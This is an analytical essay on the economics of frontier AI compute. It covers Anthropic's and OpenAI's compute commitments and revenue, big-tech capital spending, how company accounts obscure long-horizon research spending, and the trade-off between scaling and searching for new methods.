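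Buying early can also keep capacity from a competitor. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis warned that Anthropic might have to settle for lower-quality compute as OpenAI secured the best supply. Anthropic also depends on compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which build their own AI products. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

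### Why a shortage can look worse than a surplus

A newspaper seller who must order copies before knowing how many people will want one faces a small version of this problem. If *u* is the loss from each unit of demand the seller cannot meet and *o* is the loss from each unit left over, the best order is the one for which:

probability that demand does not exceed the order = *u* / (*u* + *o*)

Anthropic earned about two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, as Tully (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. If a company with the same ratio buys a dollar too little compute, it loses two dollars of sales but saves one dollar, so it is one dollar worse off. Buying a dollar too much also leaves it one dollar worse off. Because the two mistakes cost the same, it should buy enough compute to meet its median forecast of demand.

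| Assumption | *u* | *o* | Share of possible futures in which capacity is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortage loses only the immediate sale | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The customer leaves and takes $2 of later profit too | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| The company can also rent out spare chips at half price | 3 | 0.5 | 86% |
| A surplus could bankrupt the company | 1 | 9 | 10% |

In the second row, the company should buy more than it expects to need. Rivalry raises *u* because customers can go to a competitor instead of waiting. As in the third row, SpaceX rented out chips it might have used for its own models. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for them until May 2029, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Half price may be optimistic in a slump, though, because every developer would have spare chips at the same time.

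The last row is close to Anthropic's approach as Amodei described it. He said the company planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still meet its obligations if demand disappointed. Under the formula, this is right only if each dollar of excess compute does nine times as much harm as each dollar of shortfall. Bankruptcy could do that much harm, but it would happen all at once, while the formula assumes that harm grows with each excess dollar. Google and Meta have income from other businesses to cover the losses if they buy too much, so they can reasonably plan for a more optimistic forecast than Anthropic can.

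### What the cloud companies and OpenAI are spending

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for the large cloud companies are now mostly chips, data centres and power supply. The combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table shows their plans for the whole year.

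| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The October plans add up to $720–740 billion, though not all of that is for AI. Of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, for example, $51 billion went to its cloud business. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

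Google's capital spending of $51.4 billion in the third quarter was 121% of the cash its parent company Alphabet generated from operations (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the same quarter. It has to spend another $63–73 billion by the end of December to meet its plan for the year.

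The spending also creates pressure for quick results. By August 2026, Google was months late with the most powerful version of its main model. The year's budget pressured Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's new head of AI, to deliver soon, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI rents most of its chips, so its spending appears mainly as payments to suppliers. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI put at three times the 2025 figure. Adding that to the cloud companies' capital expenditure would count some chips twice, once when Microsoft buys them and again when OpenAI rents them.

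OpenAI raised the longer-term compute target it gave investors from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Its cash-burn forecast fell to $278 billion over the same months, so it was presumably also counting on more revenue. Contracts are firmer than targets, which can include capacity that a company has not yet ordered. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026) put OpenAI's non-cancellable compute purchases through 2030 at about $665 billion in August. By December the figure was $750 billion, according to *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026), which did not describe all of it as non-cancellable.

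### Why Anthropic's totals range from $518 billion to $901 billion

Anthropic had to file a prospectus describing its finances and obligations before selling shares to the public. Reuters saw a confidential draft in September 2026. Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Journalists drew at least six totals from these documents.

| Total | Version | What the total covers | Share Anthropic must pay regardless of use | Reported by |
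|---|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Draft | Six suppliers | About 80% | Almazora |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of deals, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028–2031 | Not stated | Forlini |
| $630 billion | 26 October | Seven service contracts and equipment leases | 70% ($441 billion) | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | At least $475 billion of cloud services, plus chip leases | "Much" of the cloud part | Kahn |
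| $895.4 billion | 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September and leases not yet begun | About 76% has no exit | EconoTimes |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same, updated | Not stated | EconoTimes |

The draft's total is the easiest to break down. Anthropic owed at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31.4 billion to Microsoft and $161.2 billion for equipment leases connected with the chip designer Broadcom. Those four sums make up the 80% that Anthropic could hardly avoid paying. The rest consisted of up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX, most of which Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice, and at least $20 billion for capacity from the chipmaker AMD.

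The total grew partly because Anthropic signed more contracts. By late October its deals with SpaceX were worth up to $120.5 billion. Its commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week before the first amendment, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic had also begun leasing chips for dedicated data centres, for $125.2 billion over five years. The rest probably comes from a broader count, since the November totals include leases that have not started and payments due as late as 2045.

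EconoTimes reported that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion total was for agreements that the company could end or that would begin only if certain conditions were met. The remaining $681.6 billion, or 76%, was for agreements with neither provision. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion that Anthropic expected to pay under agreements without fixed amounts.

Each of these totals covers several years. About half of the $895.4 billion is due by the end of 2030, an average of roughly $105 billion a year, and almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

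### When revenue doubles instead of tripling

Suppose a company earns $10 billion this year and expects to earn $30 billion next year. It signs contracts for $15 billion of compute and sets its other budgets to match. Revenue then reaches only $20 billion. (The figures are invented.)

| Billions of dollars | Plan | Result | Can the company cut it this year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30 | 20 | |
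| Compute under long contracts | 15 | 15 | No |
| Compute under short contracts | 2 | 2 | Yes, after a notice period |
| Staff working on products and the next model | 4 | 4 | Yes, but the next model suffers |
| Staff doing long-horizon research | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Sales, support and other costs | 5 | 5 | Partly |
| Surplus or shortfall | +3 | −7 | |

Although the company's revenue doubled, it is $7 billion short. Its long contracts now take three quarters of its revenue instead of half. To break even, it would have to cut its $12 billion of other costs by $7 billion, or 58%.

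The developer would probably cut the short contracts first, saving $2 billion. Cutting sales staff or delaying the next model would reduce revenue further, perhaps within months. Closing the long-horizon group would lose no customers this year, so managers may choose to do that even though it would cover only a seventh of the gap.

A company that overestimates its revenue also ends up with idle chips, because it has already paid for more computing power than its customers use. Any long-horizon researchers who keep their jobs could then have more compute than before, unless managers assign the spare chips to the next model. If revenue instead grows faster than forecast, the company has plenty of money for researchers but few chips for them to use.

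The company could also borrow the $7 billion or raise it from investors, but lenders and investors have just seen it miss its target. OpenAI ran into this difficulty in late 2026. In October, it reportedly expected annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. By the end of November, annualised revenue had been flat at about $50 billion for two months, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion of cash during the year, 80% more than it had forecast in January, though some of the increase may have come from higher spending rather than missing revenue. It cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and by 6 November had raised only about $11 billion.

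### Anthropic's caution and OpenAI's buying

Amodei had warned about this kind of error. In December 2025 he said some companies were "YOLO-ing" (taking reckless risks), and he later said that some rivals seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". He also said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute.

OpenAI answered in April 2026 with a memo to investors titled "Compute is the ballgame", which Kim obtained. Companies often measure their computing capacity by the electricity it uses. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates could power about 1.5 million American homes. It planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts and would reach only 3 to 4 by the end of 2026. Kim concluded that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had probably been right to buy so much, and that underestimating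 demand would hurt Anthropic.

The memo was a pitch to investors, and its forecast for Anthropic soon looked too low. By May, Epoch AI was citing outside forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google, SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave within weeks.

Kim was right that Anthropic's caution would cost it money. In the third quarter of 2026 it had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. It told investors that the short-term compute cost "significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts.

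Anthropic would have incurred most of that $5.0 billion expense anyway because it needed the chips. Its caution added only the premium, and the company did not say how large that was. A premium of about 13% would account for the whole operating loss. Without the donation charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion even at the prices it paid.

Anthropic's revenue still grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, to $17.0 billion, and adjusted profits rose slightly, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%. Nobody outside the company can tell how many sales it lost to outages and usage limits.

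OpenAI had the larger fleet of chips at the start of the year, but its growth stalled. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, linked the stall to the new model, and 虎嗅网 cited insiders who gave the same explanation. OpenAI had enough chips to serve customers whom Anthropic turned away, but the extra capacity did not make GPT-6.2 more appealing to them. The chips may still prove valuable if OpenAI's next model is popular, as GPT-6 was in September, when quarterly revenue grew by nearly 50%.

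Anthropic's mistake therefore turned out to be the cheaper one in 2026. This only weakly supports caution as a general policy, because SpaceX happened to have spare chips that Anthropic could rent at short notice. Nolan reported that Anthropic planned to replace this kind of expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that capacity came online. The long contracts it has signed for that capacity expose it to more of the risk that Amodei warned about.

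### Is it a bubble?

People who call the spending a bubble point first to falling free cash flow, which is the operating cash a company has left after capital expenditure. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. Only Microsoft's was positive in the third quarter.

Debt is also growing, and some of it is outside the developers' own accounts. A special-purpose company bought Google's chips and leased them to Anthropic. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, the leasing company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic could not pay its rent, Broadcom would bear much of the loss.

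Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, sell it compute and buy its models. Their money can therefore return to them as cloud revenue and make demand look stronger than it is. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and further cuts would make its fixed payments harder to meet.

The case that demand justifies the spending rests on how much customers already buy. Google's cloud revenue reached $30.7 billion in the third quarter, up 103% from a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026). Microsoft lowered its spending plan by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it wanted less. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who was defending his own budget, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said he expected Amazon's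 cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

Rental prices are stronger evidence on whether there is a glut of AI chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting one had risen by about 30% that year. Prices would have fallen in a glut, so there was none in the spring. Circular investment could explain part of the increase, because developers can pay for chips with investors' money as well as customers'. But investors' money alone cannot explain why Anthropic's revenue was more than twice its compute bill by the second quarter.

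High demand in 2026 is good evidence that companies will use the chips they have now, but much weaker evidence about the half of Anthropic's commitments that fall due after 2030. Investors were already uneasy in October, when Alphabet's shares fell about 10% after its results, although the company had also missed revenue and earnings forecasts.

Growth cannot continue at this rate for long. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's total only tripled, so the leading developers have been taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI calculates that once they use most of the world's supply, quadrupling every year would require AI capital expenditure to more than double annually from about a trillion dollars. It considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop if spending levels off, because even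 a flat budget would add chips for years, and companies could keep doing research and training new models with the compute they had.

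## What company accounts show about research spending

A contract for chips sets a price and a starting date, but the developer can use the chips to serve customers, train its next model or test an idea that may never work. To learn how a developer divides its chips among these uses, outsiders have to rely on leaked documents, the filings companies make when they sell shares, and estimates based on both.

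Even audited accounts can leave it unclear how much a company spends on research. The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Those payments could have paid for compute to answer ChatGPT users or to run research experiments.

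### Separating final training runs from other research

R&D compute is all the compute a company uses to develop models. It covers running experiments, generating synthetic data (training material that models produce), developing models the company never releases, and the final training runs that produce the models it releases. Denain and Wu estimate the cost of the final runs and compare it with the company's total spending on R&D compute.

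OpenAI's R&D total for 2024 comes from documents that investors received that September and journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years". Amortising a cost means recording it in instalments, so the $1 billion was one year's share of a larger cost. Epoch AI assumed two instalments, which makes the research compute cost $2 billion and the R&D total $5 billion. Three instalments would make the total $6 billion. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year.

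The cost of most final runs has to come from the number of operations each one took:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Denain and Wu use 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for most models, the figure for Nvidia's H800. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that training achieves, and dividing by 3,600 converts seconds into hours. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million.

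Developers rarely publish their utilisation or what they pay for chips, so Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for the main stage of training and $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, the same run could cost $12 million to $56 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of its time generating attempts. For that stage, they give a utilisation range of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. The choice of range affects the cost estimate because halving utilisation doubles the cost.

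To combine these uncertainties, they ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values. Each time, they applied the same utilisation and price to every model, reasoning that both mostly reflect market-wide conditions. Separate draws for each model would have let high and low guesses cancel out, making the total look more certain than it is.

Epoch AI used a different method for GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI released in the period, because it knew more about the data centre than about the number of operations. Using evidence that included satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, it estimated that OpenAI had used 40,000–100,000 chips for 90–165 days. Values in the middle of those ranges imply a cost of about $390 million, most of the estimate for all of OpenAI's final runs. The extremes imply $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure is only about a quarter of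 OpenAI's spending on R&D compute, so the finding that most of that spending went to work other than final runs is more certain than the exact percentage.

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released about three months later, to allow for the delay between training and release.

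| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending, not computation. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers decide what to try next. If experiments had half the utilisation of final runs, a final run that took 10% of the money would account for about 18% of the operations.

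### What the figures show about followers

MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, as one would expect if followers can skip the leaders' failed experiments, but Z.ai's is only slightly higher than OpenAI's.

MiniMax's result depends heavily on its video generator, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost $18 million to train, with a 90% range of $5–51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. That figure is too low because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but includes the experiments that led to them. Still, the apparent difference between leaders and followers could arise because some companies make video models and others mostly don't.

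The totals for R&D compute are also uncertain. Z.ai's total covers only compute bought from other companies, not its own hardware. For MiniMax, a separate breakdown by Epoch AI gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for a full year that includes those months, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. If the full-year figure is too low, less than 22.6% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending went to final runs.

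A low share can also have several causes. A company might run many experiments because it cannot copy the leaders, because it trains models that it decides not to release, or because it is working on something far from its next product. One figure per company, with a wide margin of error, is not enough to tell these causes apart.

MiniMax and Z.ai had far less money than OpenAI and could study its published models, but both spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final training runs. These figures count against the idea that a follower can simply copy a finished recipe. Both companies still had to find out what would run well on their own systems.

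### Anthropic's revenue and compute expense

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus gave the public what *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) called a first largely audited look into the finances of a leading AI company. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported the half-year figures. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) gave revenue by quarter, and the research firm Sacra reported the compute expense from the November amendment. The table combines these with Tully's figures. Subtracting one published total from another gives the compute expense for the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

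| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | 201% |
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.05 billion | About 146% |
| October–December 2025 | | | 145–149% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | About 72% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
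| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

Anthropic's compute spending went from twice its revenue to less than half of it in little more than a year. Spending nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but revenue grew fourteenfold. Compute's share of revenue rose again in the third quarter, as Anthropic rented expensive chips at short notice. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, compares that quarter's bill of nearly $10 billion with $433 million for all of 2023, and finds that OpenAI's compute spending was growing more slowly, about tripling each year.

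Anthropic's accounts are a fairly good guide to the compute it used in each period, because it rented nearly all of that compute. Tully found that its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. A company that buys its chips, such as Google or Meta, spreads their cost over several years, and its accounts also combine its AI laboratory with much larger businesses.

Net loss is a worse guide to research spending. Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from changes in the estimated value of notes and other instruments it had issued to investors. Its operating loss was $693 million. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, attributed the third quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion largely to computing costs. But that quarter's operating loss already included those costs and was only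 $567 million, so they cannot explain most of the net loss.

None of these figures shows research spending separately. Sacra points out that the compute and infrastructure expense covers more than serving customers, so it includes both training experiments and answering customers' questions. Anthropic's other operating costs, about $8.0 billion in the first half of 2026, include pay for researchers as well as for sales and support staff.

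Margins do not solve the problem, because they depend on what a company counts as a cost of serving customers. Palazzolo reports an 85% margin in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, which would leave costs of only 15% of revenue. Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on compute alone in its best quarter, so a margin that high must exclude most of its compute spending. Some of the excluded compute is surely for research, but some could be for free use of Claude.

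Epoch AI estimated from press reports published before the prospectus that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, $2.7 billion on inference and $2.9 billion on everything else, including staff. By this estimate, about 60% of its compute spending went to R&D. The quarterly figures suggest that Anthropic spent roughly $7.2 billion on compute that year, which supports Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion but not its split between R&D and inference.

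If R&D still took 60% of compute in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $5.4 billion on R&D compute in those six months. The share may well have fallen as the number of customers grew, but even at 26%, Anthropic would have spent about as much on R&D compute as it had spent on all compute a year earlier. Anthropic almost certainly had much more money for research in 2026 than in 2025, and customer demand for its models helped provide it.

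### Why a large research budget can contain little long-horizon research

R&D compute includes compute used to develop the next product, so a company that uses 60% of its compute for R&D could be using nearly all of that share to prepare the model it will release in three months.

American accounting rules define research as a search for new knowledge that may lead to a product, and development as the work of turning that knowledge into one. Companies only have to publish the combined total, so the same figure can include a search for a new learning method and the final adjustments to a coding model.

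Much of the 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that did not go to final runs was used for scaling experiments for a model the company already planned to build, so not all of it was long-horizon research. Denain and Wu call the work before a final run "exploration", which is accurate in that the team does not yet know which settings will work best, but the term can make the work sound more long-horizon than it is. The 90% also included basic research, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much.

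The $1 billion for "research compute" in the leaked documents is no better a measure. Epoch AI added this figure to training compute because it did not know how OpenAI distinguished the two. OpenAI could have counted an experiment on a small version of its next model under either heading.

If company accounts don't separate long-horizon from short-term research, they can hide how little of an increase in R&D spending goes to long-horizon work. In a hypothetical case, a company spends $1 billion on compute, of which 40% goes to R&D, and a quarter of that R&D compute goes to long-horizon research. The next year it spends $4 billion on compute, of which 60% goes to R&D, but only a twentieth of that goes to long-horizon research. Its spending on R&D compute rises from $400 million to $2.4 billion, while the long-horizon part rises from $100 million to $120 million.

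| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| R&D compute | $400 million | $2.4 billion |
| Long-horizon research | $100 million | $120 million |
| Long-horizon share of all compute | 10% | 3% |

At a hypothetical developer, R&D compute has grown sixfold. The budget for long-horizon research has risen by a fifth, but that research's share of the company's compute has fallen by more than two thirds. Someone could cite the larger budget as evidence that competition funds long-horizon research, or the smaller share as evidence that competition deprives it of resources. The accounts that real developers publish don't contain enough information to calculate either figure.

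The dollar amount matters most to a researcher who needs a certain number of chips to test an idea. The share is a better guide to the company's priorities and to what is likely to happen if the total stops growing. If this company's compute budget stayed at $4 billion, halving its long-horizon research would free up only 1.5% of that budget for its next model.

Measuring research by compute can also understate long-horizon work. An early idea often needs only a few people and some small models, while the next release needs thousands of chips. Anthropic similarly said that safety research generally needs less compute than training frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A group with 2% of the compute might have 10% of the researchers, so a fair picture would also need staff numbers.

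### Disclosures that would show the horizon

Developers can classify their compute by purpose. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6% of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. The estimate excluded work that improved both safety and capabilities. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that Anthropic tracks compute because the allocation shows where developers focus their efforts and because compute is among the easiest inputs to verify.

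One week is a short enough sample that a single large training run could change the shares. The figures also need precise definitions, because news outlets interpreted a second figure Anthropic published, 12%, differently. EconoTimes (*Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026) took it to be the share of R&D compute used by AI-driven research, while IT之家 took it to be the share of AI-driven research devoted to safety.

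Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a fuller system for reporting compute use. A company would log the chip-hours of every workload, along with its owner, code and data. It would then publish an estimate of its compute allocation, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the estimate. The system is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, so it separates research that makes models more capable from other research. Long-horizon work on continual learning and short-term work on the next coding model would both count as capabilities research. The logs could also separate long-horizon from short-term research if companies recorded a few more facts about each project.

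A company could report how much of its R&D compute went to projects that began less than one year ago, one to three years ago, and earlier. If almost none went to projects more than a year old, the company's promises to fund long-horizon research would look doubtful. The company would also need to describe the projects, because a team that has prepared data for one release after another may be five years old without having done any long-horizon research. A company could also make a new project look older by giving it the name of a cancelled one.

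Developers could classify compute by how far each project is from release. When managers approve a project, they would record when they expect it to reach a product, with a separate category for work that has no planned product. They would have to record this at the time because it is easy afterwards to describe a lucky discovery as part of a long plan, or a failed product as basic research.

Some projects would be hard to classify as either long-horizon or short-term research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making AI that builds better AI the core of Anthropic's business plan. Nobody knows when a model will be able to develop its successor alone, but Claude was already leading about 26% of the company's measured AI R&D work in August 2026, according to IT之家. Improving Claude's ability to do this work could both speed up the next release and advance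 a much longer project. Companies should report such work separately, because otherwise they could move a large part of their budget into whichever category looked better.

A company could report what share of its completed and cancelled projects led to a release, a method that other teams adopted, or a published result. It should weight the projects by compute so that many small failures do not outweigh one large success. If nearly everything succeeds, the company is probably choosing safe work. A low rate is harder to interpret because it could reflect ambition or poor judgement.

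Outsiders cannot work out the success rate of research projects from finished models, because the models don't show which ideas failed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to the main stage of training used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute went into developing each one. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. These estimates provide project-level evidence that company accounts lack, but they cover only ideas that were good enough for a developer to use.

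These measures would work best together. A project with no planned release, three years of steady funding and a low chance of success is almost certainly long-horizon research, but an outsider who knew only one of those facts could easily misclassify it. Outsiders could also use the figures to check statements like the one by Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, about the share of compute that goes to long-term research.

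Competition discourages AI developers from publishing details of their research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers.

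Publishing totals would reveal much less to rivals than describing projects. A rival would learn little from hearing that 8% of Anthropic's R&D compute went to work with no planned release, but might learn a lot from the name of one project. Dean and Larsen suggest a compromise in which a company describes perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. Sampling long-horizon research this way would tend to miss small projects. A project that used 1% of the compute in its category would have about a 26% chance of appearing among 30 draws.

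## Choosing between larger models and new methods

A research manager with another $200 million to spend on compute can either scale (train a larger model on more data with methods the company already trusts) or look for a new method. Both count as R&D in the accounts, but the manager can forecast results only for the larger model.

### The scaling law

The curve that Microsoft AI fitted to its ladder of models is an example of a scaling law. The loss, *L*, falls towards a floor, *E*, as a power of the compute, *C*. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

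log(*L* − *E*) = log *A* − *α* · log *C*

A team can fit this line to a few cheap training runs, then extend it to a run it has not paid for yet. The example below uses invented values for α, which is 0.15, and for the smallest run's loss, which is 1.00 above the floor. The floor is 1.90, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used for its own small models.

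| Compute | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | |
| 10 | 2.61 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.15 | 0.10 |

Each larger training run needs ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by less. But a manager can tell the board in advance roughly what the run will cost, when it will end and how low the loss will go. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. A company that has just lost customers to a rival may well prefer a modest gain it can schedule to a large one from a new method with no predictable timeline.

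### Why a new method has no such forecast

If nobody has made a method work, developers have no small runs from which to predict how it will perform at larger scale. Even when a working version exists, a small-scale test can mislead. Microsoft's team worried about ideas whose benefits shrink as models grow, but the benefits of the most important idea of the past decade grew with model size.

The Transformer is the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that almost every language model now uses. Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, the earlier design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimated the gap at about 77 times at the scale of 2017's models. A manager who had tested the Transformer only on the smallest models would have seen about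 a tenth of that advantage.

A scaling law can also mislead a company. In 2020, a team led by Kaplan published scaling laws that favoured larger models over more data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase both equally. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 experiments. Developers could extrapolate the earlier trend to predict how the same training recipe would perform at larger scale, but not to discover that another recipe was better. The machine-learning researcher John Langford has criticised scaling without research.

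### When a 4% chance is enough

Consider a company that spends $10 billion a year on compute. A method that halves this bill saves $5 billion in its first year. If the search for the method costs $200 million, the company breaks even when:

chance of success = cost of the search ÷ saving if it succeeds = 0.2 ÷ 5 = 4%

If rivals copy the method after three months and cut their prices until customers get the whole benefit, the company keeps a quarter of the saving, $1.25 billion, and needs a 16% chance of success.

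Most discoveries cut a compute bill by less than half. Amodei wrote in 2025 that frontier companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes about 2 times and occasionally about 10 times, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). The table applies these improvements to the same company and the same $200 million search.

| Improvement in efficiency | Yearly saving | Break-even chance if nobody copies for a year | Break-even chance if rivals copy after three months |
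|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | $1.7 billion | 12% | 48% |
| 2 times | $5 billion | 4% | 16% |
| 10 times | $9 billion | 2% | 9% |

The tenfold improvement saves less than twice as much as the twofold one, because no method can save more than the whole bill. A company that considers only cost savings will therefore undervalue a breakthrough. With a breakthrough, it would probably keep spending $10 billion and train a far better model, but the payoff would then depend on what customers will pay for that model, which is much harder to forecast than a saving.

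The 4% figure also depends on the method making everything cheaper, including answering customers' questions. Suppose that half of the company's compute goes to R&D and a tenth of that half to final training runs, roughly OpenAI's proportions. A method that halved only the cost of final runs would save $250 million, and the search would need an 80% chance of success even if nobody copied it. The true saving would be larger, since experiments involve training too.

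Waiting for results further raises the chance of success a company needs to break even. If the search takes five years, the discount rate is 10% and the yearly risk that a rival overtakes the research is also 10%, the required chance rises from 4% to 11%, or from 16% to about 43% if the company expects quick imitation. At a yearly risk of 30%, a company that expected quick imitation would lose money on average even if the research were certain to work.

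Nobody knows the chance of success in advance, and researchers who want the $200 million have a reason to be optimistic. Even a bet worth taking will usually fail. Suppose the chance of success is 8%, twice the lower break-even figure. Ten such programmes would cost $2 billion, and there would be a 43% chance that all ten produced nothing. Google could absorb that loss, but a company that had just missed its revenue target could not, so it might turn down a bet that was worth taking on average.

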